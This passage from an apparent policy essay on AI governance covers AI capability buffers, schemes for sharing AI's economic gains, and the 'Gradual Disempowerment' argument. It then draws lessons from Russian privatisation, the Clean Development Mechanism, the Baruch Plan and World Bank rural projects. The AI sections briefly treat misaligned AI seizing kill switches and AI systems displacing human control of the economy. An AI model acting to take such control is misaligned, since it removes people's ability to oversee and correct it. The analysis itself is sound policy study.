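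A buffer works only if it lasts long enough to finish the preparations. If open models were six months behind, programmers might repair important software in time, but a country could not replace the ventilation in all its schools and offices. Falling training costs also limit how long a buffer can last. If training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and the cost falls tenfold each year, a group with $1 million could train one in three years, even if nobody published any weights.

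A buffer also concentrates power for as long as it lasts, because a few developers and their chosen partners have the capability before everyone else. Cotra's rule that companies must sell the models they use internally would shorten this period, making a coup by the company less likely but giving defenders less time. A government could try to apply the rule to most capabilities and restrict only a few dangerous ones, such as pathogen design. The case for restricting access is much stronger for these than for AI as a whole, although the government would need enough power to enforce even a narrow restriction.

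### Paying an income without giving control

Several ways of distributing AI's gains could pay citizens the same amount but give them different degrees of control. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the main ones, assuming that each redistributes the same share of the economy.

Consider a country of 100 million people that wants to pay everyone $20,000 a year, or $2 trillion in total. It could raise the money by taxing companies and pay it out as a basic income. If capital returned 5 percent a year, a sovereign wealth fund of $40 trillion would produce the same sum. So would universal basic capital, meaning that every citizen receives income-producing assets, with a portfolio of $400,000 each. The yearly payment would be the same under all of them, but citizens would have different powers over the companies:

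| Scheme | Who owns the capital | How citizens can influence its use | If a company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners | By electing lawmakers who tax and regulate companies | The government may be unable to tax or regulate it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | By electing a government that also votes as a shareholder | The state keeps its votes and dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | By voting their own shares | Citizens keep their votes and dividends |
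| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | By redirecting, shutting down or destroying their own equipment | Depends on whether the switch still works |

Kill switches are a thought experiment that takes control as far as it can go. If robots do all the work, workers can no longer exert pressure by striking, but owners who could switch off some of the robots would have a similar power. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of building ways to destroy essential infrastructure. A hostile government or misaligned AI that gained access to the switches could do enormous damage, so giving citizens more control could create a new security problem.

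How the schemes rank depends on how they are designed and used. A democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who rarely voted. Universal basic capital could consist of non-voting shares, which would provide income but no formal control. Citizens might also sell their shares, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, so a government would probably have to restrict sales to keep ownership dispersed.

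The argument for giving people capital is that a basic income depends on others remaining willing to pay it. Trammell and Ho describe how democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed skilled workers. Education and city life also helped those workers organise strikes. If robots made labour nearly worthless, governments and capital owners would have less reason to share power or income.

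Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including poor, disabled and elderly people. Mutual enforcement can sustain these payments, because taxpayers support courts that punish anyone who refuses to contribute. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing indefinitely.

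This is good evidence that people can receive support without working, but it does not show that the support would continue if hardly anyone worked. Most pensioners used to work, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Governments today also depend on workers for taxes and public services. Payments to people who have never been able to work are a closer comparison, but those people are a small minority in a society run by others who do work. Trammell and Ho similarly argue that wealthy robot owners might keep making voluntary transfers because each expects the others to, but that a shock or a new bargain among them could end the arrangement.

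Even if citizens need capital, the government could give them cash and let them choose between shares, bonds, a family farm or relying on future payments. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to provide the capital directly. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by the rich, but individuals would have little reason to pay for that shared benefit when deciding what to buy. And a large fund might be able to invest and vote more cheaply than millions of separate owners. The second reason is stronger if wealth is likely to turn into political power. Someone who thinks democracy could easily survive the end of work might prefer the freedom that cash provides.

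None of these schemes has to force a choice between power and income, and universal basic capital can provide both. But a government that judges the schemes only by their yearly payment can't tell them apart, and may choose the one that is quickest to introduce and easiest to cancel.

### Aligned AIs in competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could collectively lose control of the economy, culture and government even if every person and company had an AI that did what its owner wanted. This could happen without any AI deliberately seizing power. They say that methods of aligning individual AI systems are not enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to do so.

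They apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. In their sense, an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's economy does this fairly well because people do most of the work and most of the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer earns money by working too.

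People influence businesses and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because businesses and governments need their work. If AI replaced that work, both forms of influence would weaken. A company that most people refused to work for could use AI instead, and people without wages would have less to spend on what they wanted.

Competition would push companies toward the change even if many of their directors disliked it. AI workers can operate continuously, and a company can copy them for the cost of computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose customers to one that did not. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make people less able to compete and speed up the replacement.

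An example with two companies shows the collective problem. Suppose each earns 3 if both keep people in charge, and 2 if both hand their decisions to AI. If only one hands over its decisions, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each company therefore earns more by handing over, whatever the other does. An AI perfectly aligned with its company would correctly recommend handing over, and both companies would end up earning 2 each instead of 3.

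Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich through investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though total production is growing. A basic income might keep people comfortable in the milder case without restoring their influence.

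Voters might demand regulation, which could remove the incentive to hand over decisions to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and would then become richer still. If they are right, a law that protects jobs might fail unless other measures also protected elections and the media from the same companies. This supports combining such measures, although Kulveit and colleagues do not test a combination.

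A more direct objection is that aligned AIs could help their owners avoid the collective problem. The two companies' AIs could negotiate an agreement to keep people in charge, then monitor whether both sides kept to it. The essay on offence-dominant weapons suggests that superintelligent systems could make such agreements very reliable. Aligned AI would then be part of the solution, provided enough competitors signed.

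Keeping people in charge may also be less of a disadvantage than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. One group might let its AI pursue power without limits, while another tells its AI to become as powerful as possible without taking final authority away from people. If the second AI is truly aligned, it can invest, research and bargain exactly as the first does and still return control to its owners, so the need to obey people would put it at no disadvantage.

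But the second group has to know that its AI is aligned. Careful checks could be slow and expensive, and a group that skipped them could grow faster. Suppose the two groups' economies start out equal, and the cautious group's grows by 25 percent a year while the careless group's grows by 30 percent. The cautious group would have about 31 percent of their combined economy after 20 years and 12 percent after 50. Its economy would be about 87 times its original size after 20 years, so its members might be very rich even as they lost influence. Cheaper checks would narrow the gap, and so would a rule requiring both groups to make the same checks.

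Another objection is that AI may not keep improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as a common assumption in accounts of this kind. Mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI while they still could, or it might leave consumers with too little money to sustain the companies building it. Such a crisis could stop the process halfway, but people would not necessarily recover the influence they had already lost.

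## Reforms that gave one instrument several goals

Researchers have closely studied two reforms that each had several goals. Between 1992 and 1994 Russia gave away shares in its state companies, or sold them very cheaply, to free the companies from politicians, make them efficient and spread ownership among ordinary people. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set up a market in carbon credits to cut emissions cheaply and help poorer countries develop. Neither reform was an experiment, which limits how firmly we can say what it caused, but in both cases we can see where serving one goal stopped serving another.

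### How Russia gave away its companies

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, explain the reasoning behind the voucher programme, which they helped to design. They argue that state firms are inefficient because inefficiency is useful to politicians. A politician who wants to prevent unrest, for example, can subsidise a factory manager to keep workers the factory doesn't need. If the manager owns shares, keeping those workers reduces the manager's profits, so the politician has to offer a larger subsidy and can afford fewer unneeded jobs. Handing out shares would also win public support for a government whose other reforms, such as freeing prices, were painful.

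The designers of Russia's privatisation expected politicians to keep buying favours from private firms unless the country also had competition, shareholders who could discipline managers, and commercial lending in place of cheap state credit. They did not claim that privatisation alone would make firms efficient.

The government first turned each larger firm into a company with shares, all of which the state owned. The firm's managers and workers then chose one of three options:

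- **Option 1:** Workers received 25 percent of the shares free, but without votes. Top managers could buy another 5 percent at a nominal price.
- **Option 2:** Managers and workers could together buy 51 percent, with votes, for 1.7 times what the firm's accounts said the shares were worth in July 1992. Inflation was so high that this was a very low price.
- **Option 3:** Managers could buy up to 40 percent very cheaply if they promised that the firm would not go bankrupt.

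By July 1993, 78 percent of firms had chosen option 2, usually to keep outsiders from taking control.

The public took part through vouchers, which 150 million Russians could each collect from a savings bank between October 1992 and January 1993 for 25 roubles, then about 5 US cents. They could use the voucher to bid for shares, sell it, or exchange it for shares in an investment fund. Most bidders at a firm's auction simply handed in their vouchers and received however many shares these would buy at the price that balanced supply and demand. The average firm had about 1,300 employees and exchanged 11,000 shares for 5,300 vouchers, or about two shares per voucher. Those shares made up only 22 percent of the firm.

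The programme was very fast. When it ended in July 1994, private owners held two-thirds of Russian industry and 40 million Russians owned shares, according to the designers' later book, also called *Privatizing Russia*.

### Who ended up with the shares

Two researchers at the privatisation agency, Joseph Blasi and Katharina Pistor, asked managers at a total of 55 firms who owned the shares after some trading had taken place. Boycko and colleagues report the averages:

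| Owners | Blasi's survey | Pistor's survey (larger firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and workers | 70% | 61% |
| Outside investors | 14% | 19% |
| The state | 16% | 19% |

The samples were small and some managers may have given wrong answers, but the two surveys agree that insiders held a large majority.

Managers owned only about 17 percent of the average firm in Blasi's survey, but they controlled much more because workers usually voted with them. Some managers threatened to dismiss workers who didn't. Others rigged shareholder votes, refused to record outsiders' purchases of shares, or physically threatened people who challenged them.

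The goals of spreading ownership and making firms more efficient conflicted over who could remove a bad manager. Thousands of small shareholders could not organise to do it. A large outside investor might, but only by gathering shares that the programme had spread among the public. Some investors did this by buying people's vouchers. At the truck maker ZIL, seven investors bought 28 percent of the company's shares, out of the 30 percent on offer. The designers welcomed these purchases because they expected large shareholders to make firms more efficient, although the purchases also partly reversed the spread of ownership. But under option 2, even an investor who bought every share at auction would face an insider majority.

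Russia could have followed a Polish plan and put the shares into large mutual funds, which would have had enough votes to oversee managers. The designers rejected this because managers would have fought it and because politicians might have captured the funds. The Sanders fund's commission would face a similar risk of political capture.

The auctions valued all of Russian industry at between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. That was roughly $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in American manufacturing. Old equipment could explain only part of the gap. Boycko and colleagues concluded that investors expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 percent of the value before outside shareholders received anything. The economist Robert Shiller doubted that the average investor was so pessimistic. Vouchers sold for less than $10 each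 during most of the early auctions, so they gave the average family little wealth and almost no control. Universal basic capital could have the same result if insiders kept a majority of the votes in AI companies.

### The loans-for-shares auctions

The voucher programme left the state with large stakes in oil and metals companies. By 1995 the government badly needed money, but parliament had banned it from selling stakes in oil companies, and privatisation had raised only about $36 million of the $1.9 billion budgeted for that year. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested a way round the ban, described in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010). Selected investors lent the government a total of about $800 million and held its stakes in 12 companies as security. If the government had not repaid them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit.

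The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves. They rigged the auctions to keep competitors out. The auction for the oil company Surgutneftegaz took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

Treisman agrees with critics that the auctions appeared corrupt, but he disputes their effect on inequality. The stakes sold were worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or 8 to 10 percent of Russia's small stock market. The best-known winners were three outside businessmen, who acquired stakes in Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel for a total of $185 million less than their market value. The existing managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz received a much larger discount, $542 million. Of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008, only eight had anything to do with these auctions.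 The voucher programme had already made some insiders rich. Treisman points out that the gas company Gazprom had given away shares worth $2.5 billion for vouchers, and that at least $1 billion of these shares went to its managers and workers.

The companies that outside businessmen bought did well once the new owners had consolidated control. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 percent at the outsiders' three oil companies, by 46 percent at the two that existing managers had bought, and by 15 percent at three state-owned ones. Since all eight sold oil, rising oil prices can't fully explain the difference. But eight companies are a small sample, and the outsiders' companies were the least productive in 1996, so they had more room to improve. The new owners had also spent their first years squeezing out small shareholders, sometimes illegally. If Treisman is right about the companies'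 later performance, the auctions improved efficiency but made ownership more concentrated.

The deals also tied business more closely to politics. A Communist victory in the 1996 presidential election would probably have cancelled them, so the lenders had a strong reason to help re-elect President Boris Yeltsin. Treisman doubts that this changed much, because the lenders feared the Communists anyway. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television network to support Yeltsin.

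The abstract of *Lawless Privatization?*, a history covering 1986 to 2005, describes the final result as the transfer of state property to a few monopolistic groups. Treisman calculates that the main industrial companies of the seven leading tycoons had revenues equal to about 6 percent of national income in 1996. One of the seven, Boris Berezovsky, claimed that they controlled half of the economy. But revenue is a poor measure of power, as Gusinsky's support for Yeltsin illustrates.

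### Vouchers, courts and auctions as separate causes

The effect of the vouchers on efficiency is easiest to see in firms that were not part of the later auctions. Brown, Earle and Gehlbach (2012), in *Privatization*, studied about 26,500 manufacturing firms from 1985 to 2004. Nearly all the privatisations in their data were in 1993 and 1994, and their estimates do not include the loans-for-shares companies. They compared each privatised firm with state firms in the same industry and year, and adjusted for its own productivity trend.

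On average, privatisation to Russian owners reduced productivity by 3 to 5 percent. Earlier research with similar methods found gains of 14 to 24 percent in Romania, 5 to 15 percent in Hungary and 2 to 4 percent in Ukraine. In Russia the effect worsened for four years after a firm's privatisation and became slightly positive only after about seven. It also improved markedly after 2002, so an assessment made in 2000 would have been harsher than one made in 2005. The disappointing early results therefore can't be blamed on the auctions.

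Some Russian regions had gains of 10 to 20 percent under the same national programme, so its rules alone can't explain the poor average. Privatisation worked better in regions with larger bureaucracies. Brown and colleagues suggest that these regions had more officials to help firms, or that corrupt officials there had to compete with one another. The researchers had no reliable data on how shares were divided between managers, workers and outsiders, so they couldn't test whether insider control caused the losses.

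Legal scholars put more weight on weak courts and company law. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Kraakman, Black and Tarassova write that they had hoped rapid privatisation would revive the economy, but came to think that it leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has good ways to control self-dealing. Self-dealing is when the people who run a company use it to enrich themselves, for instance by selling its oil cheaply to another firm they own. *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, by Fox and Heller, traces the bad governance to the way Russia structured privatisation.

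These two explanations are compatible. The insider options put outside shareholders in a minority, and weak enforcement left them unprotected. A small stake was safer in Hungary or Poland. The value of Russia's companies may have made things worse. The winner of a fight over an oil company gained far more than the winner of a typical fight in Poland, so Russia would have needed stronger courts to deter cheating.

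Rapid privatization took priority over the reform's other goals, and companies gained freedom from political control more slowly. In 1992, budget subsidies equaled 21.6 percent of Russia's national income, and cheap central bank loans to enterprises added another 21 percent. The central bank made no distinction between private and state firms, so politicians could still pay both to keep unneeded workers.

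A share register that managers could not alter, backed by courts willing to enforce shareholders' votes, might have helped. Competition and tighter credit might have done more for efficiency. Boycko and colleagues note that many Polish state firms began to reorganise before privatisation, because they faced competitors and could no longer count on subsidies. Reorganisation evidently did not require privatisation. Russia's anti-monopoly agency, however, wanted to merge firms to make their prices easier to regulate.

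The designers' main defence is that no better programme could have passed. Managers and workers had powerful lobbies in parliament and already controlled the firms in practice, so the government had to give them shares to win their support. In a 1994 paper, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny accept that politics largely determined the design of such programmes, but argue that a politically feasible programme can still serve economic goals. Jeffrey Sachs, another adviser, recalls that they all argued for "speed above perfection", because they thought private property had to become widespread before opponents could stop the reforms.

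The economist Stanley Fischer agreed that waiting for a perfect plan would have been a mistake, but he complained that the designers blamed politics for every decision they were uncomfortable with, when there was usually more than one way to satisfy the politicians. His objection seems fair for the majority stake given to insiders, because the designers explain why insiders needed a generous share but not why a smaller one would have been too little.

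### How projects earned carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions from developed countries but not from developing ones. Its Clean Development Mechanism allowed developed countries to meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries, where cuts were often cheaper. The treaty lists two purposes for the mechanism, first helping developing countries achieve sustainable development and then helping developed countries meet their targets. The mechanism became by far the world's largest carbon offset scheme, with over 4,500 registered projects when CDC Climat published *10 lessons from 10 years of the CDM*.

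Suppose a company wanted to earn credits from a wind farm. It first estimated the baseline, which was the emissions that would occur without the wind farm. The host country's government had to approve the project and confirm that it would contribute to sustainable development. An outside auditor checked the plan before a United Nations board registered the project. Once the wind farm was running, an auditor verified its results and the board issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide below the baseline. If the baseline was 100,000 tonnes a year and the wind farm emitted nothing, the company earned 100,000 credits a year, and the buyers of those credits could emit 100,000 tonnes more.

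The trade leaves total emissions unchanged only if the wind farm would not have been built without the income from credits. Such a project is called additional. Greenglass (2015) writes that reductions that are not additional are not really reductions. If the wind farm would have been built anyway, the buyer emits an extra 100,000 tonnes and nobody makes an extra cut to balance them.

Projects were paid for only one of the two goals. They earned a credit for each tonne of emissions they cut, but on development they needed only the host government's approval. A project that created 500 jobs received no more per tonne than one that created none, and a government that demanded more jobs risked losing the investment to another country. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, paying for tonnes drew effort away from development.

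Suppose credits sell for $10 a tonne. One project cuts emissions for $2 a tonne and does nothing else, while another costs $8 a tonne but also gives a village cleaner air. Investors make $8 a tonne on the first and $2 on the second, so they will fund the first even if the villagers value the cleaner air at far more than the $6 difference.

Buyers did get cheap emission reductions. UNFCCC (2011), a report by the UN's climate body, put the average cost, excluding solar power projects, at $2 a tonne for projects that could renew the period in which they earned credits and $10 for those that could not.

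### The HFC-23 projects

The most extreme examples came from factories that made a refrigerant called HCFC-22. The process also produced HFC-23, a waste gas that traps thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. Burning the gas was cheap, so a factory could install an incinerator and earn an enormous number of credits. The incinerator brought few jobs or other benefits to the surrounding area.

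The payment could also encourage more pollution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a tonne of refrigerant leaves enough waste gas to earn 300 credits, that each credit sells for $5, and that burning the gas costs 50 cents per credit. The factory would make $1,350 from the waste per tonne of refrigerant. It could then profit by making refrigerant that nobody wanted, as long as it lost less than that on the refrigerant itself, and the extra waste it burned would count as pollution avoided. Carbon Market Watch's *The Clean Development Mechanism* (2018), a report by a campaign group, says that the mechanism sometimes gave companies an incentive to produce more pollutants.

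A law requiring factories to burn the gas would have removed this incentive. A fund that paid for the incinerators and their running costs would have removed it too, because factories would have gained nothing by producing more waste. With either policy in place, the credit market could have been reserved for projects whose baselines were harder to manipulate.

### Scoring projects on both goals

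In 2007 Sutter and Parreño scored 16 registered projects on both of the treaty's goals. They judged development by whether a project created jobs, shared its returns fairly and improved local air quality. They found that 72 percent of the expected credits were likely to represent real emission cuts, but less than 1 percent came from projects likely to contribute significantly to development. None of the 16 projects was likely to achieve both goals.

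The percentages are shares of credits, not projects, so a few very large projects could dominate them. Sixteen early projects are also a small sample, and a different definition of development might have produced a better score. A working paper also called *The Clean Development Mechanism* used a broader definition and searched the documents of 409 projects for words that suggested benefits such as economic growth or new skills. It still concluded that the mechanism had largely delivered cheap emission cuts but arguably not sustainable development. Developers wrote these documents to win approval, so they probably overstated the benefits. Paulsson (2009), in *A review of the CDM literature*, found that researchers commonly thought the mechanism favoured cheap reductions over development.

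The evidence doesn't establish some critics' claim that the goals were largely incompatible because projects with large local benefits cost too much or were too complicated to attract buyers. The ordinary market never paid for development, so it offers little evidence of how much investors would have done for development if they had been paid for it.

*Clean Development Mechanism and Sustainable Development* (Nussbaumer, 2006) examines two extra incentives, which were the second instrument that the original mechanism lacked. The Gold Standard labels credits from projects that meet stricter conditions, and the Community Development Carbon Fund buys credits from projects that benefit poor communities. In January 2013 an ordinary credit sold for only about €0.50, while Gold Standard credits sold for much more. A few buyers were evidently willing to pay for more than emission cuts, but the label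 was voluntary, so buyers who wanted only the cheapest credits could ignore it.

### Projects that would have happened anyway

Later assessments of the emission cuts were much less favourable than Sutter and Parreño's. Carbon Market Watch, summarising scientific research, reports that most credits came from projects that would probably have happened without the mechanism.

The kinds of projects involved may explain part of the difference. A factory earns nothing by burning HFC-23 unless someone pays for it, so the project is very likely additional if the factory hasn't increased its waste. A wind farm or dam also sells electricity and might be profitable without credits. The projects that did more for a local economy could therefore be the ones whose emission cuts were hardest to prove.

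The tests for additionality were weak. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Did the Clean Development Mechanism Produce Low Quality Carbon Offsets?*, a clean energy developer had to show only that its expected return without credits was below a national benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is 12 percent and a wind farm would return 9 percent without credits and 9.5 percent with them. The wind farm passes the test, although even with credits its return is well below the level supposedly needed to make it worth building. If the company builds it anyway, the benchmark was probably too high or the company had other reasons to build. The Kleinman Center considers it a more fundamental problem that developers know far more about their projects than the regulator does.

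Low prices for buyers therefore took priority over the other goals. Cheap credits did not always mean cheap emission cuts, because buyers paid for the difference between measured emissions and a baseline nobody could observe.

A 2007 report by the German research institute Öko-Institut, *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?*, discusses two ways to limit the damage: capping the number of credits that European companies could use, and making each credit count for less than a full tonne. If half of all credits represent real cuts, requiring two credits for each extra tonne of emissions means that, on average, a real cut offsets that tonne. But this also halves what each credit is worth to a buyer. Projects that need the income may then drop out, while those that would have happened anyway still apply, so the share of credits that represent real cuts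 could fall below half.

Defenders point to the mechanism's scale. UNFCCC's *Achievements of the clean development mechanism* (2018) reports almost $304 billion of investment and 2 billion tonnes of emission reductions, and says 25 percent of projects protect natural resources or use them more efficiently. These totals don't refute the critics, because they include any project that would have gone ahead without credits.

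*Expectations and Reality of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2022) offers a better defence. It notes that critics attacked the mechanism as both too small and too ambitious, and suggests that its rapid success may have contributed to its troubles. Some critics did expect a lot of it. Even a well-designed credit market would be small compared with the economies of China or India, and could not have transformed their development. But this defence applies only to the scale of the benefits, because even a small market could have paid more for the projects that did most for the people living near them.

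## Reforms that tied several measures together

Investors in the Clean Development Mechanism neglected development because nobody paid them for it. A package can avoid this by giving each goal its own measure, but then people have to agree on all the measures and carry them out together. In 1946 the United States offered a package for controlling nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refused it. In the 1970s and 1980s the World Bank found it easy to start packages of rural projects and much harder to run them.

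### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after American planes bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission. Its task was to propose ways of sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and eliminating nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented the American plan on 14 June. The text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains four connected measures:

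- An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license the rest.
- Its inspectors would have access to sites in every country and would survey the world's uranium and thorium.
- Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect them.
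- Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about producing atomic energy.

If the plan worked, it would prevent nuclear war, end the American monopoly on the bomb and give other countries access to nuclear power and research.

The authority's ownership of dangerous plants made inspection easier. Only the authority could lawfully run them, so any national one would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful. But ownership also made fast punishment more important. The authority would spread its plants around the world, and Baruch warned that a country that seized one might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

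Most of the plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that March. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made it more hawkish by adding the threat of punishment and removing the veto. He did this partly out of vanity, refusing to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal.

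### Who had to go first

The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, so it had little to trade except information. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said it held "two cards", because the Americans did not know how far its nuclear research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch wanted the survey of every country's raw materials to come early, but the United States would keep its bombs and bomb factories until the controls were working. The United States could therefore learn the Soviet secrets and then abandon the process, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

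Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would lose 3 points by revealing its secrets and gain 10 if the Americans disarmed. It would have reason to start the plan only if it thought the Americans were more than 30 percent likely to finish it. A series of small exchanges can lower the stakes of each step, and the Americans could have dismantled their bombs a few at a time. But a country cannot make a factory's location secret again once a rival knows it. Inspectors' reports might also have helped the United States plan an attack on the Soviet programme.

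Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans found this as unacceptable as the Soviet Union found Baruch's plan, because the United States would have had to disarm without a strong system for catching anyone who built a bomb later.

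The two sides also argued about the veto. Soviet officials thought the United States and its allies dominated the UN, and wanted the veto as protection. Baruch insisted that a country should not be able to block its own punishment. Wallace and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the serious sanction would be war, which the other members could decide on without the Security Council. But Baruch had stressed the issue so strongly to the American public that he had little room to compromise. His package therefore contained a clause that gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to object but added very little to enforcement.

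On 30 December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The vote had little value without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Whether any offer could have succeeded

A better offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because many separate causes made it likely. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did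 not necessarily want an agreement or think one was possible.

Many American officials also had doubts. They wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years because they underestimated Soviet industry and uranium supplies. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American government was continuing the talks only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union also valued them for that purpose.

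Inspection would have been a problem under any plan. Soviet leaders would have seen a system open enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their survival. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have produced an agreement, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equally strong. They know more about American decisions than Soviet ones, and they warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result.

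Gromyko's simpler offer also failed, so we can't blame the failure mainly on the size of Baruch's package. But the package did make agreement harder, because each side had to make a sacrifice whose value depended on what the other did later. The two sides could therefore agree on the final goal and still reject every way of reaching it.

### The narrower agreements that followed

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and governments turned to what Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls "partial measures". In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to develop weapons (*Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, 2022). The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. It inspects civilian facilities and promotes peaceful uses, but unlike the authority Baruch proposed, it has no monopoly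 on dangerous activities.

The test ban of 1963 was narrower still. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most such tests from far away, so they did not need to let inspectors into their countries. Underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, remained legal.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that already had the weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan did not, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is good evidence that governments can agree on a bargain with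 several goals. Its drafters made agreement easier by setting no deadline for disarmament, so the nuclear powers could join without giving up any weapons. The treaty therefore did more to stop the weapons from spreading than to reduce the power of the countries that had them.

Signore Galilei suggests that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than targeted enforcement. The nuclear agreements fit this view, but they were also made under easier conditions. By 1963 both superpowers had large arsenals, so neither had to trust the other with a temporary monopoly. The agreements also achieved less than Baruch had proposed. The number of nuclear weapons grew from under 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and none of the three agreements required anyone to destroy them.

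According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from Baruch's failure, although some proposals, such as MAGIC, revive the idea of international control for AI. An AI agreement may be harder to reach than a nuclear one. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being a military advantage.

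### Farming, roads, clinics and schools

The Baruch Plan never took effect, so nobody found out whether its parts would have worked together. The World Bank, however, started hundreds of integrated rural development projects.

The Bank's president, Robert McNamara, committed it to this approach in 1973. Supporters argued that poor farmers faced several obstacles at once. Fertiliser does little without water, and a larger harvest earns little without a road to market. Illness and lack of schooling can stop a family from benefiting even with all of these. An integrated project therefore combined farm credit, seeds and advice with some mix of roads, clinics, schools and water supplies in one region, usually with a central office to coordinate them.

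The reasoning was plausible, but *Integrated Development, Past and Present* (Masset, 2018) finds that supporters never worked out how progress in one sector would help another. Progress in one sector could also set another back. For instance, if farms produced more and needed more labour, families might keep their children out of school.

By 1986 the Bank had started about 498 rural development projects of all kinds and committed $19.1 billion to them, according to *Rural Development Strategy Ineffective* (Sparks, 1988). Tendler's *New Lessons from Old Projects* reports that about $6.3 billion of this went to "area development projects", the Bank's name for integrated ones. There were 227 of these, according to Masset's account of the review that the Bank's evaluators published in 1988.

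According to Sparks, the review found that fewer than a third of the rural development projects it assessed had met their main objective of raising small farmers' output by 5 percent a year. Masset quotes an average economic return of 10.4 percent, barely above the Bank's minimum of 10 percent. Rural development projects also fell much further short of expectations than projects that did not target poverty.

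Graham Donaldson, who headed the division that produced the review, later gave a more favourable figure. In *Experience with World Bank Funded Rural Development* (1993), he writes that two in three of nearly 400 completed projects were satisfactory. But this figure covers all rural development projects, including those with only one or two components, so it can't be used to determine whether integrated projects failed more often than simple ones.

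### The cost of coordination

The usual explanation for the disappointing results is that the projects were too complicated to manage. Kumar (1987), in *A.I.D.'s Experience With Integrated Rural Development Projects*, reviewed 11 projects that the American aid agency had funded and found poor coordination in most of them. Decisions stalled when several ministries shared responsibility, and a ministry that controlled the money was slow to pass it on to the others. Staff on loan from different ministries had divided loyalties.

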